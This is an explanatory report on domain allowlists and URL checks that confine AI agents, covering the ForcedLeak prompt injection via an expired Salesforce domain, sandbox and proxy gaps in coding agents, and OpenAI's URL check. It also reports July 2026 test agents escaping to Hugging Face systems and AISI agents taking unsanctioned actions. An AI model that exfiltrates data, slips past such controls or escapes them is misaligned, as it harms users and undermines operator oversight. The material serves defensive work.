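For agents, the most important part of the eMudhra case is that nobody knows whether attackers used the exposed keys against software other than browsers. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a Mozilla engineer's explainer page, reports that the public logs contain no entries for the affected intermediates from the period when their keys were exposed. Attackers therefore couldn't have used the keys against Chrome, Firefox, Edge or Safari, which all require log timestamps. Many other programs don't require them, so the lack of log entries doesn't rule out attacks on those programs.

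Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* explains that the company began blocking the certificates in Safari and many apps on 19 October, but that several command-line tools on its computers, including curl, git and python3, could still accept them. Agents often use such tools to download files, fetch code and call programming interfaces. The tools rely on a separate file of trusted roots. If a certificate leads to a root in that file, they don't check whether Apple has blocked it or whether the authority has revoked it. The anoni.net community had found no fix from Apple by 2 November, more than two weeks after Chrome and Firefox users had protection.

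In *Update your CA root trust stores*, Janowski (2026) told developers using the Erlang family of programming languages that their software doesn't check for revoked certificates by default, so they had to install new lists of trusted root certificates. Many other suppliers released updates within days, but an update protects an agent only after its operator installs it.

Operators who didn't want to wait could delete roots from the list themselves, but deleting eMudhra's root wasn't enough. A second authority, Sectigo, had also signed six of eMudhra's intermediates, so each of them still had a path to a trusted root. Deleting Sectigo's root would have closed that path, but Apple warned that some tools might then reject legitimate sites unrelated to eMudhra. Browser makers instead blocked the individual intermediates, which the command-line tools couldn't do.

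This kind of gap can defeat a domain allowlist. Suppose an operator lets an agent contact only one package registry and the company's code repository. An attacker who controls part of the network and holds a key like eMudhra's could pose as either. The agent would hand over its credentials or install whatever it received, because the domain name would be on the list and the certificate would appear valid.

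An operator who already decrypts an agent's traffic at a proxy can configure the proxy to require log timestamps and keep its list of authorities up to date, whatever tools the agent uses. If the agent needs only a few services, the operator can also accept only the authorities that those services use, as Chrome did for Google's sites in 2011. The agent will then lose access whenever a service changes its authority without warning, and eMudhra's customers had to switch authorities within weeks.

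## The expired domain on Salesforce's trusted list

A valid certificate or a place on an allowlist doesn't show whether a domain has changed owners since the operator approved it. In 2025, researchers used this gap to get data out of an AI agent on Agentforce, a platform from Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records. One of Salesforce's trusted domains had expired, and the researchers registered it for about $5.

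### ForcedLeak

The researchers, who worked for Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, called the flaw ForcedLeak. Many companies have a Salesforce form on their websites where potential customers can leave their details. An attacker could use this form for prompt injection, entering text that made an agent leak customer records through a URL, as in OpenAI's example of a leaked email address.

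Salesforce already had a defence against leaks of this kind, a Content Security Policy, which is a list sent with a web page of the domains from which the browser may load images and other material. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports Noma's view that the theft would have been impossible without a way past this list. But the list still included my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had lapsed. Willison's *ForcedLeak* says that the researchers registered the domain. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes what attackers could have done with it and reports no actual theft.

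Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce began enforcing a new control on 8 September, 42 days after the report, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. The Hacker News (2025) gives the severity as 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale. The first rating was 9.1, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

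Salesforce regained the domain and corrected its policy. Its new control, Trusted URLs, is also an allowlist, but the services that run the agents enforce it instead of the browser. It is meant to stop agents from calling unlisted domains or generating links to them. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that each customer's administrators have to list every external domain their agents need. Each customer must therefore maintain its own list, and any domain on it can lapse as Salesforce's did.

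Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025 the company also required agents to ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. That would probably not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the attack needed only a web request. Trusted URLs did not end the problem of leaks either. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that another security company found new flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Attackers could again use public forms to extract company data until both vendors released patches.

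Salesforce's original list failed because it contained a domain name, while the reason for trusting that domain was its owner. SecurityWeek describes the domain as Salesforce's own, which is presumably why the company trusted it. The domain stayed on the list after its registration lapsed and that reason no longer applied. A stranger could then buy a trusted domain for less than the $10 to $15 that researchers spent on fooling domain scoring systems, and without faking anything.

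### What the buyer of an old domain inherits

In *Domain-Z*, Lever, Walls and colleagues introduced the term "residual trust" for the reputation that passes to a domain's new owner. To measure how often people abuse it, they collected 179 million domains that expired between November 2008 and July 2015. They compared these with 320,009 domains from eight public blocklists and 6.1 million domains that malware had contacted while researchers observed it.

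Of the blocklisted domains, 27,758 (8.7%) had expired before they were first listed. Malware contacted another, partly overlapping group of 238,279 domains only after they had expired. Together, the two groups make up about one in 680 of the expired domains. The risk from a randomly chosen expired domain is low, but an attacker who knows what is on an allowlist can pick an expired domain that is on it.

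Some of these domains may not be cases of abuse. Lever and colleagues call contact by malware an indicator of abuse, not a guarantee, and only 1.4% of the domains in the malware group ever appeared on one of the blocklists. They suggest the share is so low because defenders often fail to notice a change of owner and leave the domain on their allowlists. Many of the contacts may also have been harmless. Blocklisting came an average of 692 days after expiry, so some buyers may not have wanted the domain for its reputation.

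Blocklists added 784 previously expired domains from 2009 through 2012, and more than 9,000 in 2014 alone. Some of this growth probably comes from the method, since the pool of domains the team had seen expire grew every year.

A domain's bad reputation can also outlast the owner who earned it. In 2013, the makers of a film promoted it with a domain that had once sent spam, presumably without knowing this. Facebook's spam filter blocked the domain, and the film's producer and fans accused Facebook of censorship. Blocklists therefore need the same upkeep as allowlists, although a stale blocklist entry harms an innocent new owner instead of the operator.

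For *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, Miramirkhani and colleagues registered 201 expired domains for $1,464.64, about $7 each, and recorded who contacted the domains from August to December 2019. They chose domains that had been busy before they expired but that professional resellers had ignored. In the main phase, they lost only 57 of 229 candidates to other buyers.

The domains received 650 million requests from 5.5 million IP addresses in four months. Much of this was automated scanning that any server attracts, and about a third of the addresses were on blocklists. The team thinks most of the domains posed no great risk. But a few had served other software, including a statistics service for university computer labs and a common Android library. Programs kept contacting these domains, with no person looking at a page who might notice that it had changed. An agent that calls an API on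 its allowlist is in much the same position.

Expired domains can also leave residual trust outside an allowlist. Maven Central, a public registry of Java software, lets the owner of example.com publish packages under the name com.example. It checks ownership once, when the publisher claims the name. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) examined 31,853 of these names and found that the domain registrations behind 15.2% of them had ended. In 214 cases, someone published new versions after the domain had been registered again. The study did not inspect the packages, so it doesn't show that any were malicious.

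Coding agents often have permission to download from registries like Maven Central. An operator who checked the registry's own domain every day would find nothing wrong, because the change is in who controls a publisher's name within the registry. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts linked to expired domains, and it manually reviews attempts to take over an existing name. But Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found publishing under outdated claims as recently as 2026.

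### Changes of control without an expiry

A domain can change hands without lapsing. Lever and colleagues traced one domain, clicky.info, through eight owners in eight years, and not every change followed an expiry. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues describe a case in which someone bought a company that made WordPress plugins with over 20,000 active installations, gaining the trust of existing users, and then released new versions containing a backdoor.

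The polyfill.io incident of 2024 had a similar effect. Many websites loaded a free script from this domain to make newer features work in older browsers. After the domain came under new control, it sent malicious code to some of those sites' visitors. Security vendors disagree on whether the domain was sold or had lapsed. If it was sold, a site owner who monitored the expiry date would have seen nothing unusual.

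A stranger can also take control of a subdomain while the owner still holds the domain. Suppose a company points events.example.com at a rented cloud service, then cancels the service but forgets to delete the DNS record. Whoever next claims the same name at the cloud provider controls what visitors to events.example.com see. The registration of example.com remains valid, and the subdomain benefits from the company's good reputation.

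Infoblox's *Hazy Hawk* describes a group that looks for such records. Its victims include Deloitte, UNICEF and the University of California, Berkeley. In February 2025 the group gained control of subdomains of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Hundreds of new web addresses then appeared under the CDC's name, and Infoblox found that the agency's credibility raised them in search results. The group uses such addresses to lead visitors to scams and malware. An allowlist entry that covered every CDC subdomain would have let an agent reach the hijacked addresses.

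Forgotten records are common even at popular sites. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024), which studies real abuse of these records, cites an earlier search that found about 10,000 affected subdomains among the million most popular domains. Another search found 13,532 potentially vulnerable domains that pointed to abandoned cloud machines. Both figures count opportunities for attack, whether or not anyone used them.

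A forgotten record may also point to an expired domain. In *From DNS to Inbox*, Bitter (2024), head of data at Spamhaus, describes how spammers registered such domains and sent email that passed authentication as coming from the companies that owned the records. The spammers used these reputable names to advertise car insurance, but Bitter warns that others may use the method for targeted attacks.

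### Keeping an allowlist current

The table compares four of the ways operators can find or remove outdated entries, based on how well each deals with the three kinds of change.

| Remedy | A listed domain expires | The owner sells a listed domain | A stranger takes over a forgotten subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry monitoring | Can detect it before anyone else buys the domain | Misses it | Usually misses it |
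| Periodic review | Detects it at the next review | Detects it only if the reviewer learns of the sale | Detects it only if the reviewer checks that subdomain |
| Entries that expire | Removes the domain unless someone renews the entry | Helps if nobody renews, or if the renewal check finds the sale | Helps if nobody renews, or if the renewal check covers the subdomain |
| Proof of a secret key at each connection | Blocks the new owner | Blocks the buyer unless the seller hands over the key | Blocks the stranger |

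Expiry monitoring would probably have been enough to prevent ForcedLeak. The registrar of a .com domain must warn the owner about a month before expiry, a week before, and again within five days after. It usually deletes the domain within 45 days of expiry. The owner then has 30 days to recover it, and the public can register it five days after that. The domain normally does not work during those last 35 days, so a weekly test of whether each listed domain still resolves would have about five chances to detect the problem.

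People who use a site may notice such an outage. When gimp.org went offline, users of the image editor Gimp noticed within days, and the domain's owner recovered it in time. But if a domain stays on an allowlist after everyone has stopped using it, there are no users to report the outage.

Registrars send expiry warnings only to a domain's owner. Salesforce should have received them for its own domain, but an operator who lists someone else's domain gets none. The operator can instead look up when the current registration began. If it began after the operator approved the domain, the domain has lapsed and someone has registered it again. This check is easy to automate, but some registries, including Germany's, don't publish the date. The check also misses sales, because a transfer doesn't change the registration date.

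The owner's name would be better evidence, but privacy rules and proxy services now usually hide it. Lever and colleagues tried to infer changes of owner from DNS data instead. Their algorithm, Alembic, compares a domain's hosting addresses, number of lookups and administrative records before and after a given date. Each comparison adds up to one point, so a score near three suggests a new owner. In a test on 11,564 domains with 17,838 known changes of owner, the team had enough data for only 25.5% of the changes. An operator therefore can't rely on the method alone, though it may work better for busy domains, which produce more data.

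A person who reviews the list periodically can ask whether the agent still needs each domain. Such a review should have removed my-salesforce-cms.com from Salesforce's list, since an expired domain can't have been doing anything useful. The reviewer can also replace an entry that covers all of a company's subdomains with the few that the agent uses, which reduces the risk from forgotten records. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that ownership mostly ends just after an anniversary of the registration, most often the first, so they recommend checking each domain every year at that time. But an operator who checks only once a year could leave a domain on the list for months after a stranger has bought it.

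Entries that expire automatically don't depend on anyone remembering to remove them. An expiring entry for my-salesforce-cms.com would have lapsed if nobody had needed to renew it. Certificates already expire this way. In the same study, about 2.7% of certificates for newly registered domains had outlived the registration at any one time, compared with 15.2% of the Maven names, which never expire. The two groups are not strictly comparable, since the certificates all belonged to new domains and the Maven names go back up to 20 years.

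Making entries expire limits the damage. If entries last 90 days and domains change hands at random times, an outdated entry stays on the list for 45 days on average. Shorter periods reduce that time but require more renewals, and the agent loses access whenever someone forgets one. A script that renews every entry without checking it would remove the benefit.

Checking a domain's ownership at every use leaves the shortest gap between a change of owner and its detection. The Ethereum Name Service links domains to cryptocurrency wallets. Its older method checks the owner once and stores the link permanently, and about 24% of these links remain after the domain's registration has expired. Its newer method checks for a signed DNS record each time someone uses the link. If the record disappears, the link stops working, typically within minutes.

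An allowlist would need a stronger check, because the buyer of a domain also controls its DNS records and could republish the old ones. The service would have to prove that it holds a secret key that doesn't come with the domain. Browsers once supported a version of this check for any website, called HTTP Public Key Pinning, but abandoned it. According to So and colleagues, it was hard to use, a mistake could make a site unreachable, and attackers could pin keys of their own. Even a real mismatch might only mean that an administrator had made an error. An operator whose agent contacts ten services could ask each of them about a changed key, which a browser maker could never do for the whole web.

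No identity check would stop someone who buys an entire business, as happened with the WordPress plugins, because the buyer also gets the keys. The operator can still limit the damage by restricting what the agent may send even to trusted sites or, as OpenAI does, by judging each full web address instead of the site.

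## Domain allowlists around coding agents

Coding agents, which write, run and test software, suit an allowlist better than most agents. Much of what they need from the internet is code and software packages, most of which come from a modest number of well-known services. OpenAI offers allowlists for its agent Codex, Anthropic for Claude Code, and GitHub for its Copilot cloud agent and for Agentic Workflows, which can run several companies' agents. NVIDIA publishes OpenShell, software that confines other companies' agents.

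OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of what can go wrong without a domain allowlist. A user asks Codex to fix a bug, and the bug report contains a stranger's instructions that lead Codex to send part of the project's history to the stranger's server. An allowlist would stop the transfer because that server would not be on it.

### Default settings

Codex starts with no network access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's own machine asks for approval before it runs a command that needs the network. Users who turn the network on get unrestricted access unless they turn on a separate proxy, which allows only the domains they list. In the cloud version, a setup script with full internet access first installs what the project needs, and the agent then works offline. An operator who wants the agent online can choose an empty allowlist, unrestricted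 access or a preset called "Common dependencies", which contains 71 domains.

Anthropic leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default on a user's machine. When the user turns it on, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and Claude Code asks for approval the first time a command needs a new domain. For the cloud version, Anthropic pre-approved about 200 entries in July 2026, including package registries for a dozen programming languages, three code hosts and the main cloud platforms.

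The firewall around GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is on by default and allows access to a recommended list of package registries, operating-system downloads and similar services. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to set one list for a whole organisation and stop individual projects from adding to it, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Agentic Workflows starts with a smaller list of basic infrastructure. Operators can add a bundle of domains for each programming language they use, according to GitHub's *Network Permissions*.

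NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* states that OpenShell refuses every connection its policy doesn't list. OpenShell's standard image includes a policy that covers Claude Code, package installation and common git operations. Another agent, OpenCode, needs extra policy entries, according to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*.

| Product | Network access by default | What a rule can specify | Pre-approved |
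|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on a user's machine | Off | Domain | Nothing |
| Codex in the cloud | Off after setup | Domain, method | Nothing, or 71 domains with the preset |
| Claude Code on a user's machine | Sandbox off; if on, asks about each new domain | Domain, port | Nothing |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Listed domains | Domain | About 200 entries in July 2026 |
| Copilot cloud agent | Listed domains | Domain, path | Package and container registries, operating-system downloads |
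| Agentic Workflows | Listed domains | Domain; path if the firewall decrypts traffic | Basic infrastructure |
| OpenShell | Listed domains | Domain, port, program; method and path if the proxy inspects requests | Claude Code's services, package installation, git |

Codex's cloud version can limit an agent to web request methods meant for reading pages rather than sending data. OpenShell can also restrict which programs can contact a domain, for example by allowing git to reach a code host but blocking a script the agent has just written. It records a digital fingerprint of each program on first use and refuses the connection if the program later changes.

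By default, OpenShell's proxy logs requests that violate its finer rules on methods and paths, but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting with this setting and switching to blocking after a trial period, but if the operator forgets to switch, the proxy will keep forwarding forbidden requests.

### Why the check belongs outside the agent

These products check connections in software separate from the agent, because a prompt injection can override an instruction to avoid certain sites, and an agent that pursues the wrong goal may disregard it. In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system blocks the agent's commands from connecting directly to the network. They can reach only a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the hostname of each connection. OpenShell works in much the same way, so a program that ignores its proxy settings still can't get past the proxy.

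Anthropic points out that this kind of limit holds whatever the model runs, even if an approved command does more than its name suggests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes even a successful prompt injection as "fully isolated". In its documentation, the company is more cautious and calls the sandbox an incomplete boundary. In its comparison of isolation methods, Anthropic concedes that any method that permits outbound traffic can still leak data the agent can read.

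The check also covers only part of the agent. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, the typed instructions that start other programs. It does not cover the agent's built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules, or MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give an agent more tools. GitHub says Copilot's firewall also does not cover MCP servers or anything that runs during setup, and warns that sophisticated attacks may get around it. To enclose everything in one boundary, an operator has to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

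Claude Code's default settings allow some commands to run outside the sandbox. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, though an administrator can make it refuse to start instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may propose running it again outside. In most modes, a person or a second model must approve the retry unless an existing rule already permits the command. An administrator can also disable these retries.

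Claude Code's proxy also normally accepts the hostname that a program supplies without decrypting the traffic to verify it. Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious program may be able to exploit this to reach unlisted hosts. It advises operators who need stronger guarantees to install their own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

Codex, Claude Code and OpenShell, the three products that run on an operator's own machines, also refuse by default to connect to a permitted domain that resolves to the machine itself. Without this check, whoever controls the domain's DNS records could direct the agent to internal services that outsiders should not reach. OpenAI describes its version as a best effort that lowers the risk without removing it.

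### What a short list achieves

As with fast-flux domains, an operator who uses an allowlist doesn't have to predict how an unknown service will behave. Codex's preset lets an agent reach only 71 of the hundreds of millions of existing domains, so anyone stealing data has to receive it through one of those 71.

Refused connections are also useful evidence, because a coding agent with a suitable allowlist seldom has a reason to contact anything outside it. By contrast, an agent that researches open questions contacts unfamiliar sites constantly, so most alarms about them are false. When Copilot tries to reach a blocked address, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request (the proposed change that a person will review) showing the address and the command responsible. OpenAI records each decision by its network proxy and uses a second agent to sort suspicious activity from harmless mistakes, according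 to its account of how it runs Codex internally (OpenAI, 2026).

Wrongful blocks are easier to notice with a coding agent than with an agent that books a different hotel without telling the user. If a coding agent can't download a package, the program it is building often fails, which gives the user a reason to find out why. But the agent might use another available package instead, and the user might then miss the block.

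### Strangers' material on trusted hosts

A domain allowlist approves a whole site, but the danger often lies in a single file or account. GitHub, npm (the main registry of JavaScript packages) and Amazon's cloud storage belong to reputable companies, but almost anyone can open an account and put material there. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, explains that such sites create risks through both downloads and uploads. An agent may install a stranger's code or read a stranger's instructions, and a misled agent may upload private data to a stranger's account. A filter that checks only the domain can't distinguish either case from normal traffic to an approved site.

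In 2026, someone uploaded to Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models and datasets, a repository that posed as OpenAI's. It appeared among the site's trending projects before anyone found the malware in it, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*. The article argues that sites like Hugging Face grew out of open academic publishing and never built the review procedures of mobile app stores.

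Hugging Face's reputation as a company did not help in spotting the fake, and the project's popularity may have made it look more trustworthy. According to NVIDIA, its NemoClaw product, which is built on OpenShell, offers three levels of network access, and the default level lets agents reach Hugging Face, npm and the Python registry PyPI.

Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak. Yet its default list for the cloud version of its coding agent includes github.com, Google's storage service and a wildcard for every subdomain of amazonaws.com. PromptArmor advises against such wildcards because any Amazon customer can create a resource that matches.

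Operators can narrow an allowlist entry by request method or by URL path. Allowing only read methods blocks ordinary uploads, but a read request can still carry data out, as it did in ForcedLeak. A path rule can allow one GitHub project and exclude the rest. GitHub's Agentic Workflows must decrypt the agent's traffic to apply such a rule, and GitHub advises decrypting it only when an operator needs that level of control.

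Anthropic's cloud version routes GitHub traffic through a dedicated proxy, which answers API requests only for repositories that the user has attached to the session. The proxy also holds the user's real credentials and adds them to requests after they leave the agent's machine, so the agent can't leak the credentials. The proxy limits what the agent can do on GitHub more than what it can read there, because the default allowlist still lets the agent read files from any public repository through another GitHub domain.

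Package registries are harder to divide into allowed and blocked parts. A project can depend on hundreds of packages by authors the operator has never heard of, and a rule for each would be tedious to write and quickly out of date. A company can instead run an internal registry of packages it has checked, and allow the agent to reach that registry but not the public ones. Someone must then check the packages, because a domain's reputation doesn't show whether an individual file on it is safe.

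### Two tests in July 2026

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 models it was testing escaped through the only service they could use and reached Hugging Face's systems. Even an allowlist this short limited only which service the models could contact, not what they could do to it. A service with a perfect reputation may still be unable to withstand an attack by a capable agent. Every permitted service is in effect part of the barrier around the agent, so each one added is another possible point of failure.

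The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave agents open internet access in a cyber security test, and they took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had imposed no allowlist, so the result shows why a capable agent may need one, but it isn't evidence that allowlists fail. A typical coding allowlist would probably have prevented only part of the activity, because some of it took place on GitHub, which such lists usually permit.

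Both organisations had reduced the models' cyber safeguards to measure their full abilities. The incidents therefore show what such agents can do, but not how often commercial agents would do it. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

OpenAI and AISI have since tightened their controls. OpenAI accepted slower research while it fixed the weaknesses. AISI is now adding to its cyber tests the fine-grained network controls it already used in other evaluations. Staff running those tests will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

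In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes the two failures because OpenAI's agents found a way out, while AISI's were deliberately given access. He says nobody was monitoring the agents in either case. Logging refused connections alone would not have been enough, because an agent that misuses a permitted service may never trigger a refusal, so operators also have to monitor the traffic they allow.

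### Narrow and broad lists

A narrow list leaves an agent fewer ways to cause harm but interrupts more of its work, because the agent stalls or asks someone for permission when a domain it needs is missing. OpenAI says that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error", and it offers the preset to make this easier. NVIDIA recommends starting with a minimal list and checking the log of refused connections to see what to add.

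If 20 developers each run an agent that needs three unlisted domains a day, they will see 60 access requests a day between them, nearly all harmless, and may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents the sandbox partly as a way to avoid constant permission prompts, since a boundary set in advance lets the agent run many commands without asking.

Approvals can also make a narrow list broad over time. A Claude Code user can allow a domain for one session or save the permission for future sessions. In OpenShell, an approval lasts until the operator replaces the sandbox with a new one. A list that grows this way will eventually contain domains that nobody remembers approving, and these could change owners like any other old entry. Claude Code's automatic mode has a tighter option, where an approval opens a domain for only one command.

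In that mode a second model decides whether to approve. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its own staff. Its network policy permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A reviewing model can approve low-risk requests without interrupting anyone. OpenAI's published sample settings permit only Microsoft's login service and OpenAI's own domains, and block Pastebin, a text-sharing site. That list of permitted domains is far shorter than the preset for customers, which has 71.

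Automatic review makes a short list tolerable, but it brings back some of the prediction that the list avoided. The operator doesn't need a prediction about listed domains, but the reviewing model has to make one about every other domain. The reviewer also sees the agent's recent context, which may include the text that misled the agent. OpenAI limits the risk by having the reviewer refuse the most dangerous actions outright and by blocking any action whose review fails or times out.

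Sources disagree on how specific allowlist entries should be. PromptArmor recommends exact hostnames. GitHub's Agentic Workflows shows a warning when an operator lists pypi.org by itself and suggests the whole Python bundle, which GitHub maintains so that the operator doesn't have to track which domains Python's tools use. Exact entries reduce exposure, but they are more likely than bundles to interrupt work when a registry moves its files to another domain.

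The number of entries on an allowlist is a poor measure of exposure. Fifty sites where only the owner can publish may carry less risk than one wildcard for a storage service with millions of customers. An operator who wants to shorten the list without blocking much work could begin by removing shared hosts the agent doesn't need and keeping the documentation sites.

Some designs reduce the need for a broad allowlist. Codex's cloud version downloads packages before the agent starts, so many tasks need no connection afterwards. It also removes the operator's stored passwords and keys before the agent starts, but both these and the internet are accessible while the packages are being installed. For web searches, Codex by default uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, though OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

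How broad an allowlist should be depends largely on what the agent can read. An agent that works on public code and holds no passwords has little to leak, so a broad list mainly exposes it to bad packages and misleading text. An agent with access to customer records or private code needs a much shorter list, even if its user has to approve more requests. But an agent with no secrets can still harm other people through the sites it reaches, and its operator may not consider that harm when choosing the list.

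## OpenAI's check of web addresses

Coding agents can use a short allowlist because they need few sites. ChatGPT and similar assistants open pages that nobody could have listed in advance, often while they have access to the user's email or past conversations. In January 2026 OpenAI explained why it considers lists of trusted sites inadequate for such agents. Instead, it checks whether the exact URL an agent is about to open was already public.

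The check targets leaks through URLs, like the one in ForcedLeak. OpenAI assumes an attacker who can put text where the agent will read it and who can see some website's logs. Data can leak in the background when ChatGPT loads an image or previews a link, so a leak can happen even if the model's written answer is harmless, and the user may not notice.

Researchers had known about such leaks for years. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog, says the researcher reported them in early 2023 to OpenAI and to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat was also vulnerable. Microsoft fixed the problem that May by generally preventing images from loading, and OpenAI added a first version of its check in December. Willison, in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called OpenAI's fix "a bit weird" because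 ChatGPT still loaded images from other sites once a separate service had rated them safe.

It was unclear how that service decided, and the blogger later found ways around it. For a time, ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps lacked the check. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, then described the method in a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

### Redirects and ignored warnings

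OpenAI accepts that limiting an agent to well-known websites helps, but gives two reasons why it isn't enough. One is that a link on a trusted domain may redirect the agent elsewhere. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) explains that some sites offer redirects on purpose, for instance to track clicks or protect links, and that the URL of such a link contains the final destination. A person who hovers over the link sees only the trusted domain.

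A proxy like those around coding agents would catch the redirect, because it would check the forwarded request as a new connection. But the operator would still need a list long enough for ordinary browsing. OpenAI's other objection is that people visit far more than a handful of large sites, so a strict list produces frequent false alarms, and users learn to click through them without thinking.

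Anthropic has measured something similar among programmers. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. The company also had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, show each tester one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more others.

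The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and the prompts concerned commands instead of links. Anthropic also used the results to argue for replacing the prompts with automatic review. Even so, low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were low from the start. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

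People still examine some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users surely reject some of those plans because they prefer another approach, but the rejections suggest that people are more likely to examine a warning if it is rare and gives them something specific to judge.

### How the check works

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that scans public web pages and records their URLs, much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data, so nothing a user tells ChatGPT can add a URL to the crawler's record.

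When an agent is about to load a page or an image, OpenAI's software looks for the full URL in this record. If the URL is there, the agent loads it automatically. If not, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning. The warning states that the link isn't verified and may share information from the conversation. It also displays the URL, which the user can copy or open. According to Embrace The Red, once a user enters a URL directly, ChatGPT also accepts it for the rest of that chat.

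Suppose a user named Maria Lopes asks an agent to find a hotel in Lisbon, and the agent considers two URLs on the same site. The site's domain has a reputation score of 0.95 out of 1, and an operator who relied on scores would allow any domain above 0.9.

| URL | Result with a domain score | In the crawler's record? | Result with OpenAI's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| example.com/lisbon-hotels | Agent opens it | Yes | Agent opens it |
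| example.com/lisbon-hotels?guest=maria-lopes | Agent opens it | No | Agent tries another site, or the user sees a warning |

The crawler found the first URL through a link on a public page. The agent created the second by adding Maria's name. A domain score depends only on example.com, so any threshold either allows both URLs or blocks both. If the agent opens the second, the site's logs will show that somebody named Maria Lopes is looking for a hotel in Lisbon. A more accurate score wouldn't help, because both URLs are on the same site but reveal different things about Maria.

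The second URL may be harmless, since a hotel site might use it to greet a returning guest. OpenAI's check can't distinguish that use from theft because it establishes only that the crawler has never encountered the URL.

The check still avoids several failures of older reputation systems. It would probably have stopped ForcedLeak, because a record compiled beforehand couldn't have contained a URL with the stolen customer details, whoever owned the domain. Nobody has to detect abuse first, so an attacker gains nothing by switching to a new domain every few hours. Outsiders also can't use false evidence to get a site blocked, which researchers managed to do with spam blocklists, because the crawler records URLs rather than accusations.

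### What OpenAI guarantees

OpenAI's specific aim is to prevent an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". This aim is limited to quiet leaks, because a user who approves the warning may still send the data.

The guarantee is narrow, like that of a certificate, which proves control of a domain but not good conduct. OpenAI says the guarantee doesn't cover whether a page is truthful, will try to manipulate the user, or contains harmful instructions. The agent will automatically load a recorded page even if it contains a prompt injection. The guarantee also covers only data in the URL, and an agent that fills in a form can send data in the body of its request.

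Even within these limits, the protection is incomplete. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that an attacker may still be able to extract small amounts of information through URLs that are already public. The blogger calls the check a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex, but warns that OpenAI's developers may forget to apply it to new features. This concern is realistic because the macOS and iOS apps previously lacked the check.

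A public URL can also contain somebody's private information, because people sometimes expose private links by accident. *The Silent Spill* (2026) measures sensitive data in public collections of URLs. OpenAI claims only that a public URL is much less likely to contain the current user's data. An agent that opened an exposed link would seldom leak anything new, but a link's presence in a public record does not mean its owner intended to publish it.

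Independent evidence on ChatGPT's defences is encouraging but limited. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested prompt injections that try to make a model send a secret to an outsider. A model the researchers accessed through a programming interface leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials, while ChatGPT leaked it in none of 48 valid trials. If ChatGPT's true leak rate were 6% and the trials were independent, 48 trials without a leak would occur about one time in 20. The researchers could not inspect ChatGPT's internal workings and don't attribute the result to any particular defence.

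The URL check may have played no part in that result. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that most such attacks it knows of fail because its safety training makes the agent refuse. The URL check, which the company calls Safe Url, is for cases where the attacker has already persuaded the agent. It also covers pages an agent opens in OpenAI's Atlas browser and in Deep Research, which investigates a question across many sources.

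*The Framing Gap* also shows why a second defence outside the model is useful. The leak rate fell from 31.9% to zero when the model was told not to reveal the secret "in any form", but rose to 48.8% with instructions that named specific behaviours and omitted that phrase. A small change in wording can therefore undo a defence that relies on instructions, whereas a comparison of URLs gives the same result whatever an attacker has persuaded the model to do.

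### A similar rule and a stricter mode

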